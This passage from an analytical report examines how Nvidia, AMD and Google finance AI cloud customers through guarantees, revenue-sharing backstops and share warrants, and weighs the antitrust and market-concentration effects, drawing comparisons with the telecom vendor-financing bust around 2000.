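Nvidia owned shares in CoreWeave before its stock market listing in March 2025. In January 2026 it bought another 22.9 million newly issued shares for $2 billion ($87.20 each), which nearly doubled its holding. If lenders fund four-fifths of a purchase, that $2 billion lets CoreWeave buy $10 billion of equipment. CoreWeave said in its prospectus that all its GPUs came from Nvidia. The shares give Nvidia little formal control because CoreWeave's founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each.

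Nvidia has also agreed to buy any CoreWeave capacity that other customers do not take, until April 2032. CoreWeave disclosed the order, initially worth $6.3 billion, in September 2025. Nvidia may never have to pay much of this if demand stays high. The promise is still valuable to CoreWeave, because if a data centre lost its main tenant, CoreWeave would keep some income from it while looking for another.

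### How the AI Compute Partnership works

Younger neoclouds have few customers that a bank would trust for six years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*, describes the July programme as opening Nvidia's chips to start-ups that could not previously afford them. Kress explained the structure to investors in August, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It works as follows:

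1. A neocloud plans a data centre that will use Nvidia's chips.
2. Nvidia makes a "take-or-pay" commitment on part of the capacity, meaning that it will pay an agreed amount even if it doesn't use the chips.
3. A bank or fund treats this commitment as the data centre's minimum revenue and lends against it.
4. The neocloud buys the chips and rents them to AI companies.
5. Nvidia receives a share of any rental revenue above the minimum.

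Kress said this way Nvidia would "get paid twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent. She also said Nvidia was not making loans and that independent lenders judged every deal on its merits. That is technically true, but a lender who relies on Nvidia's minimum is judging Nvidia's credit as much as the neocloud's.

Nvidia receives the revenue share only where a deal meets certain criteria, and only on revenue from third-party customers, according to Kress's written commentary, which Peddie quotes in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Nvidia has not published the percentage.

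Nvidia named Sharon AI and Firmus, two companies with Australian roots, as participants in its AI computing partner programme. Sharon AI planned to install up to 40,000 GPUs and Firmus 170,000 in a 360-megawatt data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam, according to 金融界's *英伟达推出AI算力伙伴计划，以兜底支持换营收分成，首批覆盖21万张GPU* (2026), a machine-written summary of Chinese press reports. Together, the planned GPUs equal about an eighth of Nvidia's quarterly chip shipments.

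Press coverage often cites a much larger figure for Nvidia's support. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counts up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support data centres, plus more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI clouds. The headline mentions only neoclouds, but Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reports that the total also covers other large customers. The $164.5 billion appears to include the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus, which would make up almost two-thirds of it. The $36 billion of backstops for neoclouds and $3.5 billion of guarantees on AI clouds' leases account for most of the rest. The remaining $20 billion or so may include leases of around 15 years that Nvidia has signed itself and expects to pass on to other companies.

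### What the guarantee is worth

The following example uses invented terms. A neocloud wants to borrow $500 million for six years to install 11,400 Nvidia chips, which cost $456 million of that sum. The lender needs an expected return of 6 percent a year. It sees a 5 percent chance each year that the neocloud will default, and expects to recover half of its money if that happens. The interest rate r must then satisfy

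0.95 × (1 + r) + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.06

which gives 8.9 percent, close to what CoreWeave pays. Suppose Nvidia's promise reduces the chance of default to 2 percent and raises the recovery to 80 percent:

0.98 × (1 + r) + 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.06

The rate falls to 6.5 percent, and the neocloud's annual loan payment falls from $111 million to $103 million.

The chips can supply about 100 million hours of computing a year. Nvidia promises to pay for half of them at $2 an hour, which sets the minimum revenue at $100 million a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that Nvidia makes up any shortfall in cash. Nvidia takes 10 percent of revenue above the minimum.

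| Rental price per hour | Hours rented | Revenue from customers | Nvidia's gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 100 million | $300 million | Gains $20 million |
| $2.00 | 100 million | $200 million | Gains $10 million |
| $1.25 | 80 million | $100 million | None |
| $1.00 | 50 million | $50 million | Loses $50 million |
| No customers | None | None | Loses $100 million |

At a rent of $2 an hour, the neocloud gives Nvidia $10 million a year and saves $8 million on its loan, so it pays a small premium for insurance against falling rents. At $3 an hour the insurance looks expensive, but a neocloud that could not borrow without Nvidia would still be better off.

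Nvidia's revenue share is small compared with its gross profit from selling the chips, which is $342 million at a 75 percent margin. If rents stayed at $1 for all six years, Nvidia would pay out $300 million and still be slightly better off, provided nobody else would have bought the chips. If the cloud company had no customers, Nvidia would pay $600 million, less whatever it could earn by using the chips itself or renting them out.

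If rents fell as much as they did in the H100 index, a price of $3 would drop to about $1.29, near the point where Nvidia's gain disappears. That index tracked an ageing chip, and conditions in 2026 were different. Kress said in August that every cloud provider Nvidia supplies was using all of its Nvidia chips.

Nvidia defends its guarantees by arguing that its chips can be redeployed to other customers. That argument holds if one neocloud fails because of bad management, but it is much weaker if rents fall everywhere, because many neoclouds would then need Nvidia's support at once, just as orders for new chips dried up.

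Even then, lost sales would be a bigger problem for Nvidia than the guarantees. Its neocloud guarantees total $36 billion, less than half of its operating profit in the October 2026 quarter, and the payments would fall due over several years. Nvidia expects revenue of about $424 billion for fiscal 2027. If revenue fell 12 percent below that, Nvidia would lose more gross profit in one year than it would spend paying every neocloud guarantee in full.

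### The pause

Before the pause that The Wall Street Journal reported in late August, Nvidia had told some neoclouds to rent only to customers it approved, according to The American Bazaar. Nvidia also preferred them to spread their capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of renting it all to one large buyer. Some neoclouds refused, arguing that they should choose their own customers.

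These details come from unnamed people. Nvidia denied that it had paused the programme (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). Both accounts could be true, because Nvidia could hold up particular deals without ending the programme. In its statement, Nvidia said the programme was still in place but did not address the approval rule. On the earnings call the day before the Journal's report, Kress had called Nvidia a "neutral partner" to every neocloud.

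Cost seems to have been another reason for the pause. Huang asked his staff to work out whether the guarantees for smaller companies were worth the money, according to Dina's account of the Journal's reporting. In October he urged neoclouds to make their customers pay upfront. Neoclouds that are paid upfront need less help from Nvidia, but start-ups may not be able to rent from them on those terms.

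In mid-November Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was not withdrawing from financing but was "taking a very strong look" at which companies to help, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Huang returned to lead the company on 23 November. An executive at a Taiwanese chip packaging company expected him to honour earlier commitments to neoclouds, Open Magazine reports, though that is an outsider's opinion. By Nvidia's account, the programme was therefore still open in early December 2026, but selection was stricter and some deals were in doubt.

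Firmus shows why neoclouds still want Nvidia's help. In October it withdrew a planned Australian share listing, which had sought up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, after failing to attract enough global investors. Dina relays a report that Nvidia, already a shareholder, was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. John Pearce, who manages investments for a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had "a compelling story" but not a compelling valuation. Pearce objected to the price, so Firmus might have raised money at a lower valuation. In that case, an investment by Nvidia at the old valuation would mainly protect existing shareholders, and only part of it would pay for capacity that nobody else would fund.

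Neoclouds may find it harder to borrow than to raise equity. Elon Musk said in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without large revenues outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. Feeley makes a similar argument, but Musk has an interest in that outcome because his company SpaceX competes with neoclouds for chips and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs.

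### The $500 billion from banks and funds

Nvidia has also tried to bring in other companies' money. The $500 billion announced in August 2026 was to come through financing platforms set up with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. None of it had arrived by 19 November. Nvidia said the platforms still depended on final agreements.

The intended borrowers are mainly large model developers. Kress told investors that these companies were growing faster than their credit could support, and that the platforms would let them build data centres with long-term institutional money. Neoclouds could still benefit by building or operating some of the sites.

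Huang said on the same call that a gigawatt of data centre now cost about $60 billion, of which $40 billion could go to Nvidia. At those prices, $500 billion would pay for a little over 8 gigawatts and bring Nvidia about $333 billion in sales. This would not be circular financing as long as the banks and funds supplied the money and bore the losses. It would be closer to vendor financing if they lent only with guarantees from Nvidia. The companies have not said how they would divide the risk.

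Nvidia also gives its strongest customers credit by letting them pay later. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, according to the investor Tunguz. At Nvidia's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. Kress attributed the change to large orders from customers with investment-grade ratings, which most neoclouds lack. Tunguz expects Nvidia to extend more supplier financing to weaker customers as their share of its sales grows.

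### Who gets the computing power

A neocloud that needs Nvidia's approval for each customer has given up control over whom it serves, one of its main business decisions. Nvidia has ordinary reasons to want that power. It pays if the tenants leave, and ten small tenants are less likely to all leave than one large tenant is. Small customers also tend to pay more per hour, which increases the amount Nvidia receives from its revenue share.

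The preference for small companies could make the market for AI models less concentrated. Large developers can outbid start-ups for scarce capacity, and lenders encourage neoclouds to accept the large developers' bids. A programme that reserved part of each data centre for smaller companies would help some developers that could not otherwise get chips.

The same rule would let Nvidia reward or punish developers. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading model developers and could steer capacity towards them. It could also turn away companies that train their models on Google's TPUs or design their own chips, as OpenAI does. None of the reports accuse Nvidia of doing this. But a start-up that lost a rental contract would have trouble finding out why, and the fear of losing one could affect its choice of chips even if Nvidia never turned anyone away.

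Neoclouds' dependence on Nvidia begins when they borrow. In the example above, Nvidia's promise saves the neocloud $48 million in loan payments over six years, about a tenth of the price of the chips. AMD would have to cut its price by that much to match the saving. The revenue share partly offsets Nvidia's advantage, because a neocloud would not owe it on AMD chips. AMD's larger problem is that a discount would not help some neoclouds, which could not borrow at any reasonable rate without a guarantee. Google is better placed to compete, and it has guaranteed leases for data centres that use its TPUs.

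The argument in Nvidia's favour is that neoclouds give Amazon, Google and Microsoft more competition in the cloud market. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*, also describes the programme as a way to reduce Nvidia's dependence on those customers. In August Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. At Nvidia's estimate of $25 billion in sales per gigawatt for its Blackwell generation, the extra 5 gigawatts would bring it about $125 billion.

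Neoclouds provide less competition to the large cloud companies than their capacity suggests, because those companies rent from them. If Microsoft rents a whole data centre from CoreWeave and sells the computing to its own customers, those customers still buy from Microsoft. Nvidia's preference for several smaller tenants would prevent this. That preference is the most intrusive part of the programme, but it may also do the most to spread computing power.

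### Whether approving customers is exclusive dealing

Exclusive dealing restricts a company's trade with its supplier's rivals. The reported rule concerned which customers a neocloud could serve, so a neocloud could in principle follow it and still install AMD chips in another building.

US courts treat limits on whom a buyer can resell to separately from exclusive dealing, and have judged them case by case since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977). In that case, the Supreme Court declined to treat a television maker's limits on where its dealers could sell as automatically illegal, reasoning that such limits can help one brand compete against others. But Sylvania had a very small share of the television market. The reasoning protects Nvidia less because Nvidia faces so little competition from other brands.

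The rule would become exclusive dealing if Nvidia's approval depended on whether a company used rival chips, for example if Nvidia accepted only AI companies that promised not to rent TPUs. Section 3 of the Clayton Act prohibits selling or leasing goods on condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's goods, where this may substantially lessen competition. It could also apply if a neocloud had to buy only from Nvidia to receive a guarantee. The published descriptions of the programme mention neither condition.

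Even with such a condition, the programme might cover too little of the market. In the example, $600 million of commitments supports $456 million of chip sales. At that ratio, $36 billion of commitments would support about $27 billion of sales, or 6 percent of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027, far below the 30 percent or so that courts usually look for. But in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court said that a monopolist's exclusive contracts may break the law even when they close off less of the market than courts normally require.

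Australian law may fit the reported rule better. Section 47 of the Competition and Consumer Act defines exclusive dealing more broadly, to include supplying goods on condition that the buyer not resupply them to particular people or groups. The authorities would therefore not need to show that Nvidia had restricted purchases from AMD or Google. A challenge would still be difficult, because such a condition is illegal only if its purpose or likely effect is to lessen competition substantially, and a court would also have to decide whether renting out computing counts as resupplying chips.

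### Lucent, Nortel and the telecom start-ups

Critics of Nvidia's financing often point to the telecom industry around 2000. The United States had opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, and dozens of start-ups raised money to build networks. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest telecom equipment makers, lent the start-ups money to buy equipment. By 2000 Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue, and Nortel about $3.1 billion.

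The start-ups needed new money every year to cover their losses. When investors stopped providing it, many went bankrupt and could not repay the equipment makers. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for such bad debts in fiscal 2001.

In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of its customers, Winstar, which offered businesses fast wireless connections. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused a further loan, and another telecom company, IDT, bought most of what was left for about $42.5 million. Winstar's bankruptcy trustee sued Lucent, and in 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Lucent to return a $188 million loan repayment, because Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment long before Winstar needed it. The court treated Lucent as an insider, a category bankruptcy law usually reserves for directors and others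 who control a company.

That ruling gives Nvidia a reason, apart from any antitrust risk, not to require its approval of neoclouds' customers. If a neocloud failed, its other creditors could cite the approval rule as evidence that Nvidia controlled the business and try to recover payments Nvidia had received.

Nvidia compares favourably with Lucent financially. Its $36 billion of neocloud backstops equals about 8 percent of its expected annual revenue. The full $164.5 billion that The Information counted is about 39 percent, a larger proportion than Lucent's. But Nvidia earns that much operating profit in a little over six months, whereas Lucent's commitments were more than six times its annual profit. Nvidia has also mostly promised to pay only if something goes wrong, while Lucent lent money at the start.

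Demand also differs, since most of the optical fibre that telecom companies had laid carried no traffic in 2001, while Nvidia's chips were in short supply in 2026. But the telecom industry had strong demand forecasts too, and it will only become clear whether there is enough demand for chips when supply catches up. Unused fibre stayed useful for decades and later made internet service cheaper. Chips lose much of their value within about five years, so a bust would leave behind mainly buildings and power connections.

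The telecom parallel is most useful for judging how vendor financing affects concentration. Vendor loans paid for many new competitors for a few years, but did not make them able to survive as independent companies. After the crash, those that remained merged or sold themselves to the established telephone companies. SBC, one of the old regional monopolies, bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI soon after. Among the vendors that had made the loans, Lucent merged with Alcatel in 2006 and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

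Neoclouds could follow the same path. Feeley expects companies with strong credit and their own power supply to buy failed neoclouds at a discount. The buyers would probably include the large cloud companies, so a wave of failures could leave the cloud market more concentrated. Nvidia would then have fewer and stronger customers, most of them with their own chips. It therefore has good reason to keep some neoclouds in business through a downturn, even at a loss.

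### Calls for disclosure

Since 2002, US accounting rules have required companies to disclose the most they could owe under their guarantees. Nvidia does so, but it also supports customers through purchase commitments, leases and shares, which appear in different parts of its accounts. On the August earnings call, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya added up everything in Kress's written commentary and got about $500 billion. More than half of that was orders to Nvidia's own suppliers, which have little to do with helping customers.

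Taiwanese chip executives expect US rules that could require more disclosure and clearer terms in the financing contracts, according to Open Magazine. The government had not proposed such rules. Their aim would be to protect investors and lenders, who need to know how much Nvidia could lose, when it would have to pay, and whether several customers are likely to fail together.

Competition authorities need to know whether a neocloud may buy rival chips, which customers Nvidia has refused, and why. Investor disclosures rarely contain these details, and publishing them could help rivals copy each other's prices. The FTC can obtain them confidentially by ordering companies to hand over their contracts, as it did for its 2025 partnership study.

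## AMD's share warrants and Google's guarantees for customers who switch

Nvidia's challengers also pay their customers, and AMD appears to pay far more per chip than Nvidia does. AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta up to 320 million of its shares, about 16 percent of the company, for almost nothing if they buy 12 gigawatts of its AI chips. Google guarantees the rent on data centres for its TPUs, and the start-up Cerebras has given OpenAI rights to its shares. Economists worry less about these payments than about similar ones from a dominant vendor, because challengers' payments help customers leave the dominant vendor. But most of the benefit goes to a few very large buyers.

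### The terms of AMD's warrants

AMD issued its first warrant, to OpenAI, on 5 October 2025. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each until October 2030. It earns them in tranches as it buys chips, directly or through third parties such as cloud companies. The first tranche vests once AMD has delivered 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the last vests once purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach targets that rise to $600 for the final tranche, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use any tranche.

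OpenAI has committed to buying only the first gigawatt. If it stops there, it loses the rest of the warrant. AMD redacted the vesting schedule, so the size of each tranche and the lower price targets are not public.

Meta received nearly the same terms in February 2026. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the same number of shares, exercise price, gigawatts and final price target, and an expiry date in February 2031. Meta has also committed to only 1 gigawatt. Unlike OpenAI, it will get a version of the MI450 tailored to its own workloads.

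AMD began shipping the MI450 in the autumn of 2026. None of the warrant shares had vested by 26 September, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years. The first capacity is due in 2027. The warrant allows for purchases through third parties, but the companies have not said whether this capacity counts towards the 6 gigawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

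### What the warrants cost

*AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) values the stock covered by each full warrant at about $72.6 billion as of late November 2026. That implies a share price of about $454, which is too low for the final tranche to vest, so the table counts only the shares that could vest at each price. It assumes six equal tranches, one per gigawatt, and that $454 is high enough for the first five to vest.

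| AMD share price | Shares vested after 6 gigawatts | Their value | Value per gigawatt | Compared with $16.7 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $454 | 133 million | $60.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 60% |
| $600 | 160 million | $96 billion | $16 billion | 96% |

The last column depends on an uncertain chip price. On a call about the Meta deal, AMD (2026) said only that it expected "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". The table uses $100 billion, the most the deal could be worth according to Fortune (2026). Colliander (2026) cites a Reuters figure of up to $60 billion over five years. If the chips cost $60 billion, the shares would be worth slightly more than the chips even at $454 each.

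AMD probably did not plan to give such a large discount. Just before the OpenAI deal, it had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion, according to RTÉ, or about $165 a share. A sixth of the warrant was then worth $4.4 billion, roughly a quarter of the price of a gigawatt of chips. The discount has grown because AMD's share price has since nearly tripled. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports that the share price passed $600 at one point in 2026, but the public terms don't show how long it must stay there for the final tranche to vest.

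AMD and OpenAI agree in the warrant to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. Unlike an ordinary discount, however, a warrant costs AMD no cash. A 60 percent price cut would mean selling the chips below cost if AMD's gross margin on them was below 60 percent. A warrant instead reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company. Someone who owns 1 percent of AMD today would own about 0.84 percent if both customers exercised their warrants in full.

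The warrants first reduced AMD's reported profit in the third quarter of 2026, when the company recorded a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion. AMD excludes this charge from its adjusted earnings, which were $2.09 a share, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules. Colliander explains that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, so the charge grows when its share price rises.

A warrant also costs shareholders least when AMD does badly. If the share price falls, later tranches may not vest and the vested shares are worth less, while an ordinary discount would cost the same. The customer gains if AMD succeeds, so it has a good reason to help AMD fix its software. For a customer with five vested tranches, a 1 percent rise in AMD's share price is worth about $600 million.

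It is harder to judge whether AMD's shareholders came out ahead. On the February call, the analyst Vivek Arya said AMD was giving Meta about $30 billion of stock in return for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, which seemed like "an even swap". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that the deal would raise earnings per share and improve AMD's products for other customers. Investors already knew about the dilution and seem to have agreed with Su, since Fortune reports that AMD's shares rose more than 9 percent before the market opened that day. At $454 a share, however, the five tranches would be worth about twice the income that Arya expected.

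### Google's guarantees and Cerebras's deal with OpenAI

Google has used guarantees to bring its TPUs to outside customers. In August 2025 the bitcoin miner TeraWulf agreed to lease data centre space in New York State to the neocloud Fluidstack for ten years. Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations under the $6.7 billion contract, and in return received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf. The announcement did not name the chips, but The Information reported the following month that Fluidstack would host TPUs at the site.

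Google made a similar promise in September 2025, covering $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's $3 billion lease from Cipher Mining. In December it backed a 15-year, $7 billion lease at a Louisiana campus that the data centre developer Hut 8 was building for Fluidstack and Anthropic, in which Google holds a stake. TeraWulf planned to open its buildings in stages during 2026, and the Louisiana site was due later.

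In the TeraWulf and Cipher deals, the landlord paid for the guarantee with its own shares. If those shares are worth more than Google's expected losses, Google profits from the guarantee as well as getting its chips into more data centres. AMD has given similar guarantees on a smaller scale. At the end of March 2026 it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of its partners' data centre leases, and it said it might receive warrants for such guarantees.

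Google's guarantees probably explain only a small part of the TPU's growth, because they are small compared with the roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs in Anthropic's October 2026 filing. They matter most to small cloud companies with little credit of their own.

Cerebras had less money to offer than Google and needed customers more. Its 2024 prospectus showed that 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year came from one customer, the Emirati company G42. OpenAI's January 2026 contract, for 750 megawatts and more than $10 billion, therefore changed the company's prospects. According to Colliander, OpenAI has since increased its commitment to $20 billion and received Cerebras warrants in return. The Information reported in April that OpenAI would also provide about $1 billion to fund Cerebras's data centres.

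The 750 megawatts are due in stages through 2028. In February 2026, OpenAI released a fast coding model that ran on Cerebras's chips.

### Why an entrant's payments can help competition

AMD's payments are unlikely to cut Nvidia off from the customers it needs. AMD's data centre revenue nearly doubled to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Even with ordinary server processors included, that is only about 8 percent of Nvidia's. If OpenAI and Meta bought every chip from AMD, Nvidia would still have enough other customers to pay for its next design.

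An entrant may also have to pay a customer to switch because the first large order brings costs that later orders do not. Suppose a developer must spend $3 billion once to adapt its software to a new chip, which then saves it $1 billion per gigawatt. The developer gains $3 billion if it buys 6 gigawatts but loses $2 billion if it stops after 1, so a cautious developer might not try the chip. If the vendor pays the developer $2 billion to buy the first gigawatt, the developer breaks even on the trial.

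Some of the first customer's work also benefits later customers. Su said that at least 95 percent of the software work on Meta's custom chip could be reused elsewhere in AMD's business. Meta has little reason to consider those benefits when it chooses a chip, so without a payment it might do less of this work than would be best for the industry.

AMD must order parts long before it sells the chips. At the end of March 2026 it had $25.7 billion of unconditional purchase commitments, of which $18.3 billion was due by the end of the year. Such commitments are less risky when a large customer has promised to buy at least 1 gigawatt of chips.

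If the payments mainly cover these first-order costs, later customers should need less. Anthropic's deal gives this some support. In July 2026 AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of GPUs and to invest up to $5 billion in the company (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). AMD will receive shares for its money this time, so the investment is a discount only if AMD overpays for them. But AMD may also have had more bargaining power, because chips were scarce by then and Anthropic needed capacity.

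Payments for switching can still be wasteful. In *Paying Customers to Switch* (1997), the economist Yongmin Chen modelled two firms that offer discounts to each other's customers. The discounts lower both firms' profits, but customers do not always gain, because some go through the trouble of switching only for the discount, without getting a better product. This objection is weaker when the payment helps a small vendor become a lasting alternative, a possibility Chen's model does not include.

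### How a dominant firm can use the same discount

The same percentage discount can be much harder to beat when a dominant vendor offers it. Suppose a customer needs 100 chips and can run only 30 of them on a rival's hardware. The dominant vendor charges $40,000 a chip, or $36,000 if the customer buys all 100 from it, so buying all 100 costs $3.6 million. If the customer buys 30 chips from the rival, it loses the discount on the other 70 and pays $2.8 million for them. The rival therefore has to charge less than $26,667 a chip, a third below the dominant vendor's list price, to beat a 10 percent discount.

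Janusz Ordover and Greg Shaffer showed in *Exclusionary Discounts* (2013) that such offers can shut out a rival if customers face switching costs and the rival is short of money. The dominant vendor may even sell the chips the rival is competing for below cost, because it earns enough on its other chips. In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed that a dominant firm may not need to pay every customer for exclusivity. If it signs up enough of them, the rest are too few to support an entrant, and each customer may accept a small payment because it expects the others to sign.

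In its 2005 lawsuit against Intel, AMD said it had lost sales to such discounts. It said it had offered Hewlett-Packard a million free processors, but HP took only 160,000 because it would have lost Intel's rebates by taking more. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly over rebates to computer makers. In 2022 an EU court annulled the part of the decision on rebates because the Commission had not properly shown that they could shut out an equally efficient rival. By then, Intel had paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their disputes.

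AMD's warrants also reward large orders, but a customer earns them based on how many gigawatts it buys from AMD, regardless of what it buys elsewhere. OpenAI can earn its whole warrant while buying most of its chips from Nvidia. American courts have been tougher on rebates that depend on the share of a customer's purchases going to one supplier. In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the dominant maker of heavy-truck transmissions, whose long-term agreements rewarded truck makers for buying between 70 and 97.5 percent of their needs from it.

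### What happens when Nvidia matches the offer

A dominant firm can often outbid an entrant for the same customer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose a vendor earns $10 billion a year without serious competition. If a rival wins a large first customer, prices fall, and the vendor then earns $5 billion a year and the rival $2 billion. The vendor would therefore pay up to $5 billion a year to keep that customer, while the rival would pay at most $2 billion a year to win it. The other $3 billion of the vendor's lost earnings would have gone to other customers through lower prices, but those customers don't take part in the bidding.

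If the dominant vendor matches every offer from an entrant, the customer they are competing for gets a discount and the entrant sells nothing. An entrant that expects this may not develop a chip, and then the customer doesn't get the discount either. But a rule against matching would stop Nvidia from cutting prices in response to competition.

Nvidia can match AMD cheaply because lenders trust its credit and its products bring in more revenue per gigawatt. At the default risk assumed earlier, Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus would cost it about $1.2 billion a gigawatt, or 3.5 percent of its hardware sales there. AMD's warrants cost about $10 billion a gigawatt at the November share price. Nvidia's guarantee also comes with near-exclusivity at the site, so it does more than match AMD's price.

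So far, Nvidia's offers have not stopped large customers from ordering elsewhere. One likely reason is that keeping a second vendor in business helps OpenAI and Meta bargain in later deals, so they gain from buying elsewhere even when Nvidia's price is the same. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters, as cited by Colliander, that AMD's incentives probably played some part, but that the larger issue was pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia. Nvidia also had little reason to outbid AMD for every order while customers were buying all the chips it could make, though that could change when the shortage ends.

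### Whether only the largest buyers benefit

AMD meant its warrants for large customers. Asked whether every buyer would now want one, Su said that probably "only a handful of companies" were deploying chips on this scale. OpenAI has warrants from both AMD and Cerebras, and Colliander reports that the chip designer Marvell has given Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. AMD also committed $1 billion to Meta's own share offering in October, according to *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026).

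The warrants' effect on the market for AI models depends on whose customers OpenAI and Meta win. The earlier revenue estimates give Anthropic 53 percent of the market and OpenAI 31 percent. If the warrants help OpenAI take 5 percentage points from Anthropic, the HHI falls by about 170 points. If OpenAI takes them from small developers instead, the HHI rises by roughly 300 points. Meta sells little access to its models, so its warrant is more likely to add a competitor than to strengthen a leader. The warrants could not have had any of these effects by September 2026, because neither customer had yet earned any shares.

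If OpenAI and Meta exercised their warrants in full, each would also own about 8 percent of AMD, giving them a combined 16 percent of a chip vendor that their rivals need. The warrants carry no votes until they are exercised, but ABI Research observes that the deals give both companies more influence over AMD's future products. An 8 percent stake is small enough for the HSR Act's exemption for passive holdings, but a customer that helps design AMD's chips may not count as passive. Under the OpenAI warrant, any required antitrust review must end before AMD delivers the shares.

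The two deals would increase competition in the chip market only modestly at first. Spread over five years, they come to 2.4 gigawatts a year. Nvidia's forecast revenue for fiscal 2028, at $40 billion a gigawatt, corresponds to about 18.5 gigawatts. If these were the only sales, AMD would have 11 to 12 percent of them and the HHI would be close to 8,000, still more than four times the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. AMD could lower prices by more than its market share suggests, because a customer can use a credible offer from AMD to bargain with Nvidia. Small developers can rarely do that, though they would benefit if Nvidia cut its prices for everyone.

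They would also benefit from the software that OpenAI and Meta help AMD improve, provided they can rent AMD's chips. TensorWave could have rented some to them. It had 35 megawatts of capacity in November 2026 and expects to run more than 450 by early 2028, but OpenAI has reserved 457 megawatts, which would take nearly all of TensorWave's expected capacity.

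## Investors with stakes in competing AI companies

Amazon and Google each own about a seventh of Anthropic, rent it computing power and sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers of AI models. When a company owns part of a rival, it profits from the customers the rival wins, so it has a reason to compete less hard. That reason is weak while the shares carry no votes, and the purchase contracts and confidential information that come with the shares affect competition more.

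### Who owns what

Anthropic's owners are the best documented because the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the stakes and spending commitments of Amazon and Google from the final prospectus. The OpenAI percentages below for Amazon and Nvidia assume that both paid the 2026 funding round price.

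| Investor | Company | Stake | Control | Linked purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | No votes | At least $110 billion of cloud services by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | No votes | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, plus shares bought at the listing | No votes on the shares bought at the listing | $30 billion of cloud services |
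| Nvidia | Anthropic | Probably under 4% | No votes on the shares bought at the listing | Up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems at first |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | OpenAI's foundation appoints the board | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to about 6% | As above | 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 3.5% | As above | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity |
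| Nvidia | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Reportedly up to $2 billion | Elon Musk controls SpaceX | Nvidia chips that xAI rents from a separate company |
| Nvidia | Mistral | Not public | Not public | 18,000 Nvidia chips for Mistral's own cloud |
| Nvidia | Intel | About 4% | Voting shares | Processors that Intel will make for Nvidia |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was 27 percent in October 2025, has probably shrunk. The 2026 funding round created new shares equal to about 14 percent of the company, which would reduce Microsoft's stake to about 23 percent unless it bought many of them. Most of Amazon's $50 billion investment in that round was conditional.

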